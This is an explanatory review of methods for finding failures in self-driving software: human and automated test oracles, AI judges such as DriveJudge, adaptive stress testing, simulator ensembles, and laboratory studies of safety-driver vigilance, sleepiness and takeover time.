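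People can also review the rules before any test runs. Three specialists compared each extracted rule with the traffic law behind it, and more than 93% of their ratings were favourable. They objected, for example, to a rule that a car should slow down at a 50 km/h sign, since it might already be driving more slowly. Another rule required the car to keep its current speed at a green light, so a stationary car would not move off. Liang and colleagues say that a later step avoids such mistakes by matching rules only to suitable clips.

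The specialists' agreement with one another was 0.94 for the Californian rules and 0.42 for the German ones, where translation may have caused some of the disagreement. Both figures are higher than the 0.25 for the drivers who judged the clips. The groups and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it's plausible that people find it easier to agree on what a rule should say than on whether a particular piece of driving was reasonable.

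### Experts with the final word

In the 2021 tests of Apollo by Piazzoni and colleagues, experts could overrule the automated measurements. The team designed 50 test cases and listed 25 problems, but the paper doesn't report how often the experts overruled the automated result, so we can't tell how many failures they added. The experts also saw that result before reaching their own verdict, so even a count of reversals would not have shown what they would have noticed on their own.

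The case descriptions show that people also contributed by spotting flaws in the tests themselves. In one case, a parked truck hid a pedestrian who was about to cross, and the car slowed down and passed the test. The team noticed that the simulator had given Apollo the exact position of every road user, including hidden ones, so the pass was no evidence that a real car would cope. In another case, the car failed because it didn't move at a yellow light, though the team acknowledged that the light had stayed yellow for an unrealistically long time.

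Piazzoni and colleagues attributed 7 of the 25 problems to the test set-up or to the connection between the simulator and Apollo. A developer who assumed that all 25 were faults in Apollo would have spent time looking for some of them in the wrong program. A study that only compares pass/fail verdicts does not measure how well reviewers diagnose the source of a problem.

### Checks built from human judgement

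A team could also use human opinions to design an automated check, then apply it to any number of runs without a reviewer. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) collected 126 measures of driving quality from research on human drivers, such as studies of people distracted by phone calls, and kept 26 that suited a simulator with one car on an empty track. Then 63 people watched clips of 10 to 15 seconds and rated the driving on a five-point scale. The car's average distance from the centre of the lane had the strongest correlation with the ratings (−0.64), with cars that strayed further getting lower ratings.

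These raters didn't agree closely either. Their agreement was between 0.2 and 0.4 on most of the questionnaires, and the researchers discarded two on which it was lower. Discarding them is reasonable when the aim is to find measures that people respond to consistently, but it may also have removed some of the driving that is hardest to judge.

The human ratings had little influence on the finished check. They eliminated only one of the 26 measures, maximum speed, which the simulator capped anyway. The other 25 each correlated with the ratings on at least one of three tracks. A program set the thresholds by searching for values that would raise few or no alarms on a healthy driving model and as many as possible on deliberately damaged copies of it.

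The researchers then applied the check to a second driving model, Chauffeur, and 33 damaged copies of it. They knew in advance which copies they had damaged, information that the studies with volunteers lacked. They report that the better versions of the check caught between 73% and 100% of the damaged copies, with false alarms on 0% to 7% of the track.

The top of that range overstates how well the check works. A damaged copy counted as caught if the check raised an alarm on any stretch of the track. With a 7% false alarm rate, the check also raised alarms on two stretches when the healthy model was driving, so the healthy model would have failed by the same standard. The 73% result is more convincing, because a check made of seven measures caught 24 of the 33 damaged copies and raised no alarm on the healthy model. However, the researchers chose this combination from 28 after seeing the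 results. With a stricter setting, the same seven measures raised false alarms on 39% of the track.

The researchers had left out every copy that crashed or crossed a line, so simple checks for those events would have missed all 33. The more detailed check found most of them without a reviewer. But it covers only lane keeping in a simulator with no other traffic, and can't be used to judge whether a car should have stopped for a light. Jahangirova's 2025 keynote, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, presented the same approach of choosing measures by how well they match human ratings.

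The proposal by Chia and colleagues would keep people involved for longer. A program first infers a rough check from unlabelled runs. People then review the runs that are hardest to classify, and the program uses their answers to revise the check. If a reviewer says that the drone should never fly faster than 15 km/h, the program adds that limit and applies it to every run. If a reviewer mentions a situation missing from the data, the program can generate more runs of that kind. This would use reviewers' time well when the check's verdicts are uncertain.

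A program that sends people only borderline cases will miss failures that an automated check passes by a wide margin. For example, a car that drives through a red light in the exact centre of its lane is nowhere near the limit of a lane-departure rule, so the program would not select that run for review. Chia and colleagues also suggest sending people the runs that resemble no others, which might catch some of these failures, provided that the simulator recorded the colour of the light.

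They list conflicting human feedback as an unsolved problem. Conflicts would be routine if reviewers agreed as little as the drivers and volunteers above did. A check trained by one reviewer would learn that person's habits, such as how much to slow down in snow, and apply them to thousands of runs.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in pictures as well as text, could watch all the runs that people have no time for. But some of the published figures on how well AI judges agree with people come from judging answers about driving videos, so they don't show whether a model can tell good driving from bad. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V3 marked written answers to questions about driving clips and agreed almost perfectly with people (a kappa of 0.96) on a sample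 of 100 responses. *Robusto-2* (2026) used a model to compare the answers that people and AI models gave about five-second driving videos. On 73 pairs of answers, the model's agreement with a human annotator was between 0.39 and 0.58, depending on the question.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA searched a large collection of recorded human driving for passages that scored badly on a standard set of rules for collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Annotators then decided whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. They judged only 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows to be failures. In one example they considered acceptable, the driver crossed a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck.

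The team scored each automated judge by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen acceptable clip above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 50%. On 1,083 test clips, the results were:

| Judge | Chance of ranking the acceptable clip higher |
|---|---|
| Standard rules | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1, a general model from Google | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI | 48.6% |
| DriveJudge, trained on the human labels | 78.9% |

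GPT-5.4 scores much higher on plain accuracy, with up to 76.7% of its verdicts correct, but a program that passed every clip would have matched that because 76.7% of the test clips were acceptable. Both general models already have newer successors, and neither had seen the annotators' labels, while DriveJudge had trained on thousands of them. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of those labels than of the limits of general models.

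In DriveJudge, a model selects the rules that apply to a scene and ordinary code calculates how well the car followed them, so the system doesn't rely on the model to judge distances. A model trained on the same labels to give a score directly reached only 68.7%, against 78.0% for a version of DriveJudge of similar size. The rules themselves limit this approach. Even when the researchers used the human labels to decide which rules to ignore, the verdicts matched the annotators' in only 93.8% of cases.

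The team looked for clips that the rules had scored poorly, and the study shows that people would dismiss most of those low scores. The team didn't look for bad clips that the rules had scored highly, so the study doesn't show how many additional failures people would detect. A reviewer who sees only flagged runs has the same limitation. The drivers in the recordings were human, and their mistakes may differ from those of driving software.

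Sun and colleagues also tested whether the judges could pick the better of two possible paths for the car. An earlier team had produced the reference answers with GPT-4, and people had then verified them. DriveJudge chose the preferred path 82.8% of the time, while the two general models did so about 55% of the time, not much better than guessing. Before the test, the researchers removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs because neither path was clearly better. They argue that forcing a choice in such cases only adds noise. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the 82.8% applies only to the clearer three-quarters of the pairs.

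## Experiments that use people to find failures, compared with more automation

People can also help before there are any runs to judge, by choosing tests the software is likely to fail. Random testing finds very few failures once the software is good. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it, with errors added to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs when a search program chose the errors. A human searcher therefore has to improve on automated search, which is much harder than improving on random testing.

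### How adaptive stress testing works

The program used adaptive stress testing, which Lee describes in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) as a way to find the most likely path to a failure. Lee's example was a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk.

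At each step of the simulation, the search program controls what happens around the car. In the crosswalk test, it set each pedestrian's acceleration and the size of the errors in the car's sensor readings of their positions and speeds. The simulator then advances the scene, the driving software reacts, and the search program receives a score. Over many runs, the program learns which choices bring the highest total score, a technique called reinforcement learning. It works without access to the driving software's internal workings, because it uses only whether the car crashed and how likely the chosen events were.

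Leaving out an optional term, the scoring in Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, amounts to

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car crashes} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time runs out without a crash} \\ \log P(a) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of the event $a$ that the program chose, $d$ is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, and $\alpha$ is a large penalty. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total for a run that ends in a crash is the logarithm of the probability of everything that led to it. A crash that takes ten events with a probability of one-half each would score −6.9, and one that takes ten events with a probability of one-tenth each would score −23. A run without a crash does far worse. In the 2019 experiment it cost 10,000 points,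 plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. The program therefore learns to cause a crash first and then looks for a more likely one.

People still have to supply the probabilities, and the search can settle on one kind of crash and stop looking for others. It will also exploit any weakness it finds. In the 2019 test, the car's driving program was deliberately simple and did not react to pedestrians until they were in the road, and the search used that flaw to cause collisions.

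Many crashes found this way are of little use to engineers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the car was usually not at fault. In one example, a pedestrian walked into its side as it drove past. They changed the scoring so that a crash counted only if the car had broken a set of written safety rules. Every crash found afterwards involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. Because the search kept finding similar crashes, they also tried rewarding crashes unlike the earlier ones.

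### Human labels in the search score

Human judgement can be put into a search through labels as well as written rules. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) used labels to test a driving program on a simulated three-lane motorway. The search controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each of which could change lane to the left or right, speed up, brake or carry on. Standard scoring needs a probability for every combination of those choices, which is hard to model because drivers react to each other, so Du and Driggs-Campbell rewarded danger instead.

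People looked at moments from simulated drives and labelled each one as dangerous or safe. A neural network then learned to predict the labels from the vehicles' actions and the tested car's view of the traffic around it. During the search, this classifier scored each new moment several times, with some random variation between passes. The mean of those scores, $\mu$, estimates the danger, and their variance, $\sigma^2$, shows how unsure the classifier is. The search score became

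$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car crashes} \\ -\infty & \text{if time runs out without a crash} \\ (1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $h(s)$ is a simple measure based on the gap to the vehicle ahead in the same lane, and $\beta$ puts the two parts on a similar scale. When the classifier is confident, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero and the human-trained score decides almost everything. When it is unsure, the gap gets more weight. The shift is smaller than it sounds, because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The human-trained score therefore keeps at least three-quarters of the weight, however unsure the classifier is.

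For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with the gap measure alone. They then calculated what share of each crash run was unsafe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule set that Corso and colleagues had used. These rules work out a minimum safe gap from how far each vehicle travels while stopping. Ignoring reaction time, and assuming that both vehicles brake equally hard, it is

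$$d_{\min} = \frac{v_1^2 - v_2^2}{2b}$$

where $v_1$ is the speed of the vehicle behind, $v_2$ is the speed of the one in front, and $b$ is their braking. At 30 and 25 metres per second, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, the gap should be at least 20 metres.

In one of two starting configurations, the human labels raised the median share of unsafe states from 21% to 32%. The share also rose in the other configuration, where the results fell into several clusters.

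These figures cover only runs that ended in a crash, and they measure how much of the run the car spent in danger, not how many crashes the search found. A search that found 10 crashes with a median of 32% could easily be less useful than one that found 50 with a median of 21%. There is still some reason to prefer the more dangerous runs, since a long stretch of bad driving gives engineers more to correct and makes it less likely that the crash was unavoidable. But a car that drives perfectly for a minute and then swerves into a lorry also has a serious defect, and it would score close to zero on this measure.

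The gap measure is also a weak baseline. Du and Driggs-Campbell tried one other automated score, based on how strongly the driving program preferred its best action to the average one, and it helped only slightly. They didn't include a search rewarded directly for breaking the safety rules, although both had worked on that idea with Corso in 2019. Since they judged the results mainly by those rules, such a search might have done as well without any labels. The labels may capture dangers that the rules miss, but a comparison scored by the rules can't show that. People also labelled more of the states in the new crash runs as dangerous, which is unsurprising because the search was designed to find states they would label that way.

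### Driving by what the software sees

*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) involved people more directly in the search for failures. Two people sat in a driving simulator with separate controls for the same car. One drove while seeing only the output of a perception network, which showed what the network classified as road, vehicles and pedestrians as blocks of colour. If the network missed a pedestrian, the driver couldn't see them either. The other person saw the true scene and braked or steered when the car was about to do something dangerous. Each intervention ended the drive and saved the three seconds before it.

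The average distance between interventions was 3.34 km. The researchers collected 50 cases involving pedestrians, with 30 images each, swapped these 1,500 images into a training set of 5,100, and retrained the network from scratch. The new images contained more pedestrians than the old ones, which alone might have improved the network. To control for this, the researchers built another training set of the same size, with about as many pedestrian pixels but no cases found by people. They also sent the same two people out on a second series of drives without telling them which network they were using.

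| Training images | Pedestrian score, critical scenes | Pedestrian score, ordinary scenes | Mean km between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.460 | 0.494 | 7.73 |
| Extra pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 | 7.52 |
| Human-found cases | 0.568 | 0.538 | 13.84 |

The pedestrian score is the area the network correctly marks as pedestrian, divided by the total area that is marked as pedestrian or actually is pedestrian. A perfect network scores 1. On 21 new critical scenes, the human-found cases raised the score by 0.108, but extra pedestrians alone raised it by 0.080, so only about a quarter of the gain was specific to the cases people had found. On ordinary scenes, the extra pedestrians helped slightly more than the human-found cases. The paper's text reports a gain of 2.19% and no benefit from extra pedestrians, but these results match its average over all object types, not its pedestrian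 scores.

In the driving tests, the distance between interventions nearly doubled. This looks more impressive, but it is based on only 11 interventions with the human-found cases, 13 with the original images and 21 with the extra pedestrians. If interventions happen at random, two equally good networks would differ by as much as the original network and the one trained on human-found cases about four times in ten. The result is encouraging, but a few more drives could change it.

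The 3.34 km figure also depends on a deliberately bad network. The researchers stopped its training after 5 passes through the data so that it would make more mistakes, while the retrained networks had 200. Full training on the original images alone more than doubled the distance, to 7.73 km. People would have to drive much further to find failures in a good commercial system. Kowol and colleagues reply that cases from the bad network still improved a fully trained one. The scores on critical scenes support this, though most of the improvement could be achieved just by adding more pedestrians to the training images.

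Some interventions may also not have involved a failure. After each one, the pair labelled it as a missed pedestrian, a missed vehicle, a broken traffic rule or "intervening out of boredom". The paper doesn't report how often they chose boredom. As with takeovers on real roads, the reason for an intervention needs separate evidence. The person driving also learned to ignore false pedestrians that appeared briefly, because they had seen nothing there a moment earlier. A planning program might have braked for these false pedestrians, so the set-up could hide some failures of the complete car.

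In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) used the same simulator and handled boredom more carefully. Two students completed 160 drives of up to ten minutes in clear weather, rain, fog and darkness. If a drive reached the time limit or ended because of boredom, the analysis counted it as time without a failure, which statisticians call censoring. The researchers recorded 48 failures, 39 of them with a network trained only in clear weather.

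| Conditions for the clear-weather network | Pedestrian score | Interventions in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.487 | 4 |
| Rain | 0.368 | 5 |
| Fog | 0.024 | 13 |
| Night | 0.063 | 17 |

The students' interventions mostly confirmed what the pedestrian scores had already shown. A program can calculate those scores without any drivers, because the simulator tracks every pedestrian's position. The researchers in the 2022 study could have used the same information for a harder test, by having a program pick the 50 moments when the network most badly missed a pedestrian in the car's path and then retraining on those. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the cases people found were better than those a program could have chosen. The 2023 paper also compared networks trained for one kind of weather with a network trained for all of them, and advised caution because there were so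 few data points.

### More simulation without more people

A team could spend the same money on better automated search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents a program that runs every test road in two simulators at once and searches for roads on which the car strays far from its lane, by a similar distance, in both. The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five more times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it recurred in all three simulators. With equal time limits of up to six hours, 70% of the sampled failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches that used one simulator.

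Part of that advantage comes from the experiment's design. Failures from the new program had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from a single simulator had to recur in two. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and by that measure the results were mixed. Single simulators generally produced more failures in total. For one of the three lane-keeping systems, the best single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair. For another, two of the three pairs found significantly more than any single simulator.

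The main benefit may therefore be to the people who read the results. More than half of the sampled failures from a single simulator didn't recur in other simulators, and an engineer using only that simulator would have had to investigate them. Human reviewers can also do some of this filtering. The experts who tested Apollo traced some of the problems they found to the test set-up. The study of simulator pairs had no human reviewers, so it can't show which method of filtering is cheaper.

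*SimFusion*, from 2026, saves time by running some scenarios in a fast, simple simulator instead of a slow, detailed one. A classifier predicts from each scenario's settings whether the two simulators will give the same verdict. The scenario runs in the simple simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise. The researchers confirmed the reported failures in the detailed simulator. In the same search time, this method found 2.1 times as many failures on average as the detailed simulator alone.

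| Scenario | Hours per search | Failures, detailed simulator only | Failures, both simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 76 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 2.5 | 129 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

Near misses counted as failures. In the pedestrian scenario, a test failed if the moving car came within a metre of the pedestrian. Many of the failures were alike. When the researchers grouped similar ones in that scenario, the combined method had found examples from 94% of the groups and the detailed simulator from 60%. The combined method therefore found more than three times as many failures as the detailed simulator, but only about 1.6 times as many kinds.

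The method also requires training data for the classifier, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware, the driving system in the pedestrian test. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. A team that ran only one three-hour search would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone, so the method saves time only if the team reuses the classifier.

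The paper's figures suggest that much of the improvement it attributes to the classifier came just from mixing the simulators. In the lane-change scenario, the classifier found 22% more failures than choosing a simulator at random. Random choice must therefore have found about 36, more than twice the detailed simulator's 16.

Some failures still went undetected. When the researchers took a sample of runs that had passed in the simple simulator and repeated them in the detailed one, the car failed 20% of them in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane-change scenario. A reviewer watching the simple version would probably have missed these failures too.

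### What a fair comparison would hold equal

These gains cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The human labels made crash runs more dangerous, and the two-person simulator improved a network's recognition of pedestrians. The simulator pairs raised the share of failures that recurred elsewhere, while *SimFusion* raised the number of failures. The software ranged from a deliberately undertrained perception network to complete driving systems. Liang and colleagues' comparison of hand-written and machine-extracted traffic rules was also inconclusive.

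A rough calculation suggests that computers find failures much more cheaply than people do. In the second series of drives by Kowol and colleagues, the car averaged about 18 km/h, so the 3.34 km driven per case took 11 minutes, or 22 minutes of paid time for two people. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each case costs $11. Warner and colleagues put the computing cost of adaptive stress testing at about 2 cents per crash. A second search program, which uses a generative model to produce increasingly dangerous sensor errors, cost 52 cents per crash.

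This calculation favors the search programs in some ways. It leaves out the staff time needed to tune them and connect them to the truck's software. The 2-cent crashes mostly followed a similar pattern and depended on sensor errors that were less likely than those in the 52-cent crashes. The more expensive program caused nine crashes in 300 runs, but four were physically unavoidable, so the five that the truck should have prevented cost about 93 cents each. However, the people had an easier target. They tested an undertrained network, while the programs tested a commercial truck that had survived 2,000 random runs.

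A fair trial would give every team the same version of the driving software, the same simulator, the same range of scenarios and the same total budget, including wages, labelling, preparation and computer time. If one team gets a human searcher for a 40-hour week at $30 an hour, the other should get an extra $1,200 of computing, which would rent the computer in the truck study for 1,000 hours at $1.20 an hour.

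The teams would also need the same definition of a failure and the same rule for grouping duplicates. Somebody outside both teams should rerun the failures in a simulator that neither team used during the search. The main result would be how many distinct failures happened again in the rerun, and how many of those only one team had found. Several people should take turns as the human searcher, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's skill.

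A useful addition would be a team in which a person supervises the automated search and changes it when it gets stuck. If the program keeps finding one kind of crash, another 1,000 hours of computing may produce thousands of near copies. An engineer who notices the pattern and excludes it could be more useful than those extra hours. Corso and colleagues tried a bonus for unfamiliar crashes, which automates part of this job, so the fully automated team should be allowed to use it too.

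## Laboratory experiments on people watching an automated car

A safety driver may have two seconds to make a decision, while a person who designs tests or reviews recordings can spend an hour on one. Psychologists mostly study real-time supervision in driving simulators, where they can make the car fail on purpose and record whether anybody notices. This lets them count missed failures, which road records don't show. But most participants are students or other ordinary drivers, and many know that a failure is coming.

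### Vigilance, complacency and bias

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied radar operators and found that they detected fewer rare signals as time passed, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partially automated driving, reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes of a task and that performance levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. The review describes two possible causes: paying attention to a dull task may use up a limited mental resource, or the mind may wander.

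To measure the decrement, researchers present many hazards during a session and compare early detection with late detection. They also need to count false alarms, because a person who becomes more reluctant to respond will catch fewer hazards without seeing any less. A standard measure of sensitivity separates the two:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the share of harmless events that the driver flags, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a driver starts by catching 90% of hazards and flagging 10% of harmless events, for a $d'$ of 2.6. If detection falls to 63% and false alarms fall to 2%, $d'$ is still 2.4, so the driver has mostly become more reluctant to flag events. If detection falls to 63% but false alarms rise to 20%, $d'$ drops to 1.2, so the driver has become much worse at telling hazards from harmless events. An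 instruction to take over whenever in doubt could help a good deal in the first case, but not in the second.

Automation complacency comes from trusting the system and doesn't require tiredness. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) draw on a review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey to explain it. Drivers who are confident that the system will handle almost every situation become complacent and give it less attention. A safety driver could therefore be complacent in the first minute of a shift if the previous fifty shifts were uneventful. Researchers can measure complacency by recording how often a person checks the system, for example with eye tracking.

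It is hard to say how much checking is enough. A driver who checks less after a month without trouble may be dividing their attention sensibly. A single missed failure is weak evidence of complacency, because even a driver who checks at a sensible rate will sometimes miss one.

Solís-Marcos and colleagues favour underload over complacency as an explanation. Underload is the idea that people give less attention to a task when it demands very little of them. In their experiment, 20 people drove a simulator in six stretches of five to six minutes, three manual and three automated, while listening for occasional high-pitched tones. The brain's electrical response to the tones was weaker during automated driving. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation, because the participants had never used driving automation and the researchers had told them that it wasn't fully reliable. Fatigue doesn't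 explain the difference well either, since the stretches were short and came in random order, although the response also weakened as the session went on.

Automation bias means deferring to a machine's verdict. A person may overlook a failure because the program reported none, or accept the program's false alarm. The clearest way to measure this bias is to give people the same cases with and without the program's verdict, including some where the verdict is wrong. A safety driver often has no explicit verdict to defer to, although a car's steady speed as it approaches a junction implies that the way is clear.

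### Detection during a 40-minute drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people monitoring the road from an automated car show the same decline in vigilance as radar operators. McWilliams and Ward report that the experiment had 22 participants, a 40-minute simulated drive and 15 critical events, about one every three minutes. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

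The 30% is a relative fall, not a miss rate. A driver who began by catching 90% of hazards would end at 63%, and one who began at 50% would end at 35%. Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reports that in a follow-up by the same group, the ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes. Greenlee said in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers must stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". That is too strong for a fall of this size, since participants were still catching roughly four-fifths as many hazards at the end as at the start.

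People might get worse at any task after 40 minutes, so their performance with an automated car needs to be compared with their performance when driving manually. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes an experiment in which Greenlee and colleagues made that comparison. Participants had to press a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously in their lane and ignore vehicles that had stopped safely. Their performance held steady during manual driving, but during automated driving false alarms increased and participants became worse at distinguishing dangerous vehicles from safe ones. This is more worrying than if they had only become more cautious about responding.

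The effect also appears in real cars. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study of people driving a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Vigilance fell more when the cars steered and controlled their own speed than when people drove manually, but the size of the fall varied considerably between cars. A decline measured in one car may therefore be a poor estimate of the decline in another, even with similar drivers.

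Measuring a decline in one person's performance requires many hazards, which means the hazards are no longer rare. Nine of the 20 papers in McWilliams and Ward's table instead used a single critical event, which keeps the event surprising but tests each person only once. To measure the effect of time, researchers must then compare different people after drives of different lengths. The longest drive in the table lasted an hour.

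### Sleepiness

Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving*, studied people supervising a car that never failed. At a NASA laboratory, 59 people each completed two simulated drives of about 48 minutes in random order, driving one manually and supervising the other with their hands on the wheel. They had kept to their usual sleep schedules, about six hours a night.

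Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which occur as a person starts to fall asleep. After each drive, participants took a five-minute reaction test, in which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. The researchers ran the experiment three times, with different people each time, and the third group listened to music they had chosen.

| Group | Rolling eye movements, supervising | Rolling eye movements, driving | Lapses after supervising | Lapses after driving |
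|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Second | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Third, with music | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

All three groups showed more signs of sleep and said they felt sleepier when they supervised the car. This is strong evidence because the same people did both drives and the result was replicated twice. The evidence on reactions is weaker. In the first two groups, average reactions were 16 and 22 milliseconds slower after supervising, and the first difference could be due to chance. At 100 km/h, a car travels only about half a metre in that time. The lapses matter more, but they were measured in a button-pressing test after the drive, and nobody had to take over from the car.

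In the group with music, neither reaction times nor lapses differed significantly between the two drives. Flynn-Evans and colleagues conclude that music is not a suitable remedy because the signs of sleep remained. They may be right, but participants were not randomly assigned to have music, so the experiment can't show how much the music helped.

### Looking at the road is not enough

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator as control passed between them and the car. The share of time they spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving (p = 0.51), so this comparison doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's discussion that people paid more attention to their surroundings when they drove manually. They looked more at a tablet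 showing the automation's status during automated driving than during manual driving, and people who trusted the system more tended to look at the tablet for longer.

Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers looked at the road 75.4% of the time when driving manually but only 41.2% of the time under automation. Participants in that study, and in most of the earlier work they discuss, had something else to do while the car drove, whereas participants in Cai and colleagues' own experiment did not. Banning distractions such as phones and films may therefore solve much of the problem of where people look, which is encouraging for test programmes that can enforce a ban.

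However, the windscreen measure covered roadside scenery as well as the road, so it could include time people spent looking at advertisements instead of supervising the car. In the study by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, 27 people completed two 10-minute drives, one manual and one automated, and passed ten roadside billboards on each. They were more likely to look at the billboards during the automated drive, and more likely to recognise them in a surprise test afterwards.

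Drivers may fail to avoid a hazard even when they are looking at it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After about 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, a vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

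With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. The figure also combines two kinds of obstacle, and some drivers may have decided that a bag wasn't worth braking for. Still, the experiment used real cars and did not prepare the drivers with a long series of practice failures. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation: the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. A camera that checks whether drivers are looking at the road would not have detected this problem.

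Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) report a more favourable result in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*. Participants did visual tasks of various lengths, then saw a road scene and pressed a button if it contained a hazard. How long they had looked away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly they reacted. The researchers conclude that an imminent hazard in view captures attention automatically.

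The two results are compatible because pressing a button requires only that the person notice the hazard, while Victor's drivers also had to decide that the car would not deal with it. That decision may be the hardest part of a safety driver's job, since a car that will brake late looks the same for a while as one that won't brake at all.

### How much time a silent failure leaves

A silent failure is an automation error that comes with no warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which twenty staff and students from the University of Leeds watched a simulated car steer itself around a bend at 18 mph, on a road three metres wide. Several seconds into each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift. Participants had to pull a paddle behind the steering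 wheel and bring the car back. Each completed 192 trials, with 28 different failures ranging from negligible to urgent.

The researchers measured urgency by time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody did anything. For a car in the middle of its lane that stops turning and goes straight on, it is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{\sqrt{Rw}}{v}$$

where $R$ is the radius of the bend, $w$ is the width of the lane and $v$ is the speed. Mole and colleagues give two examples with lanes 3.65 metres wide. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car doing 60 mph leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds. On a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres, a car doing 70 mph takes 2.7 seconds.

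They then measured how much of this time was left when the person took over. In seconds, the average came to about

$$t_{\text{left}} = 0.33 + 0.36\,t$$

People therefore used up almost two-thirds of any extra time that a gentler failure gave them. The table applies the formula to three failures.

| Time until the car leaves the lane | Average time to take over | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
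| 2 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 1.05 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.23 seconds | 1.77 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 3.51 seconds | 2.49 seconds |

One explanation is that people take longer to notice a small drift because they add up evidence of an error before they respond. A developer who assumes that a driver always reacts in one second will be about right for an urgent failure but far too optimistic for a slow one. The slow failure is still safer because the driver has more time left at takeover, but the difference is smaller than the developer would expect.

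In half the trials, participants also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button when they heard certain ones and kept count of them. The task left their eyes free. It reduced the time left at takeover by about a tenth of a second and made the timing of responses roughly 10% more variable, though the 10% figure is uncertain. The first steering correction was also about 12% weaker than in equally urgent takeovers without the task.

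The participants left the road only nine times, in 0.25% of trials. To estimate how other drivers would do, Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate many hypothetical people, each with their own average response and variability. They assumed that anyone who took over with less than half a second left would go off the road.

| Simulated failures that end off the road | No second task | With second task |
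|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds until the car leaves the lane | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| More than 4 seconds | about 0.5% | about 1.5% |

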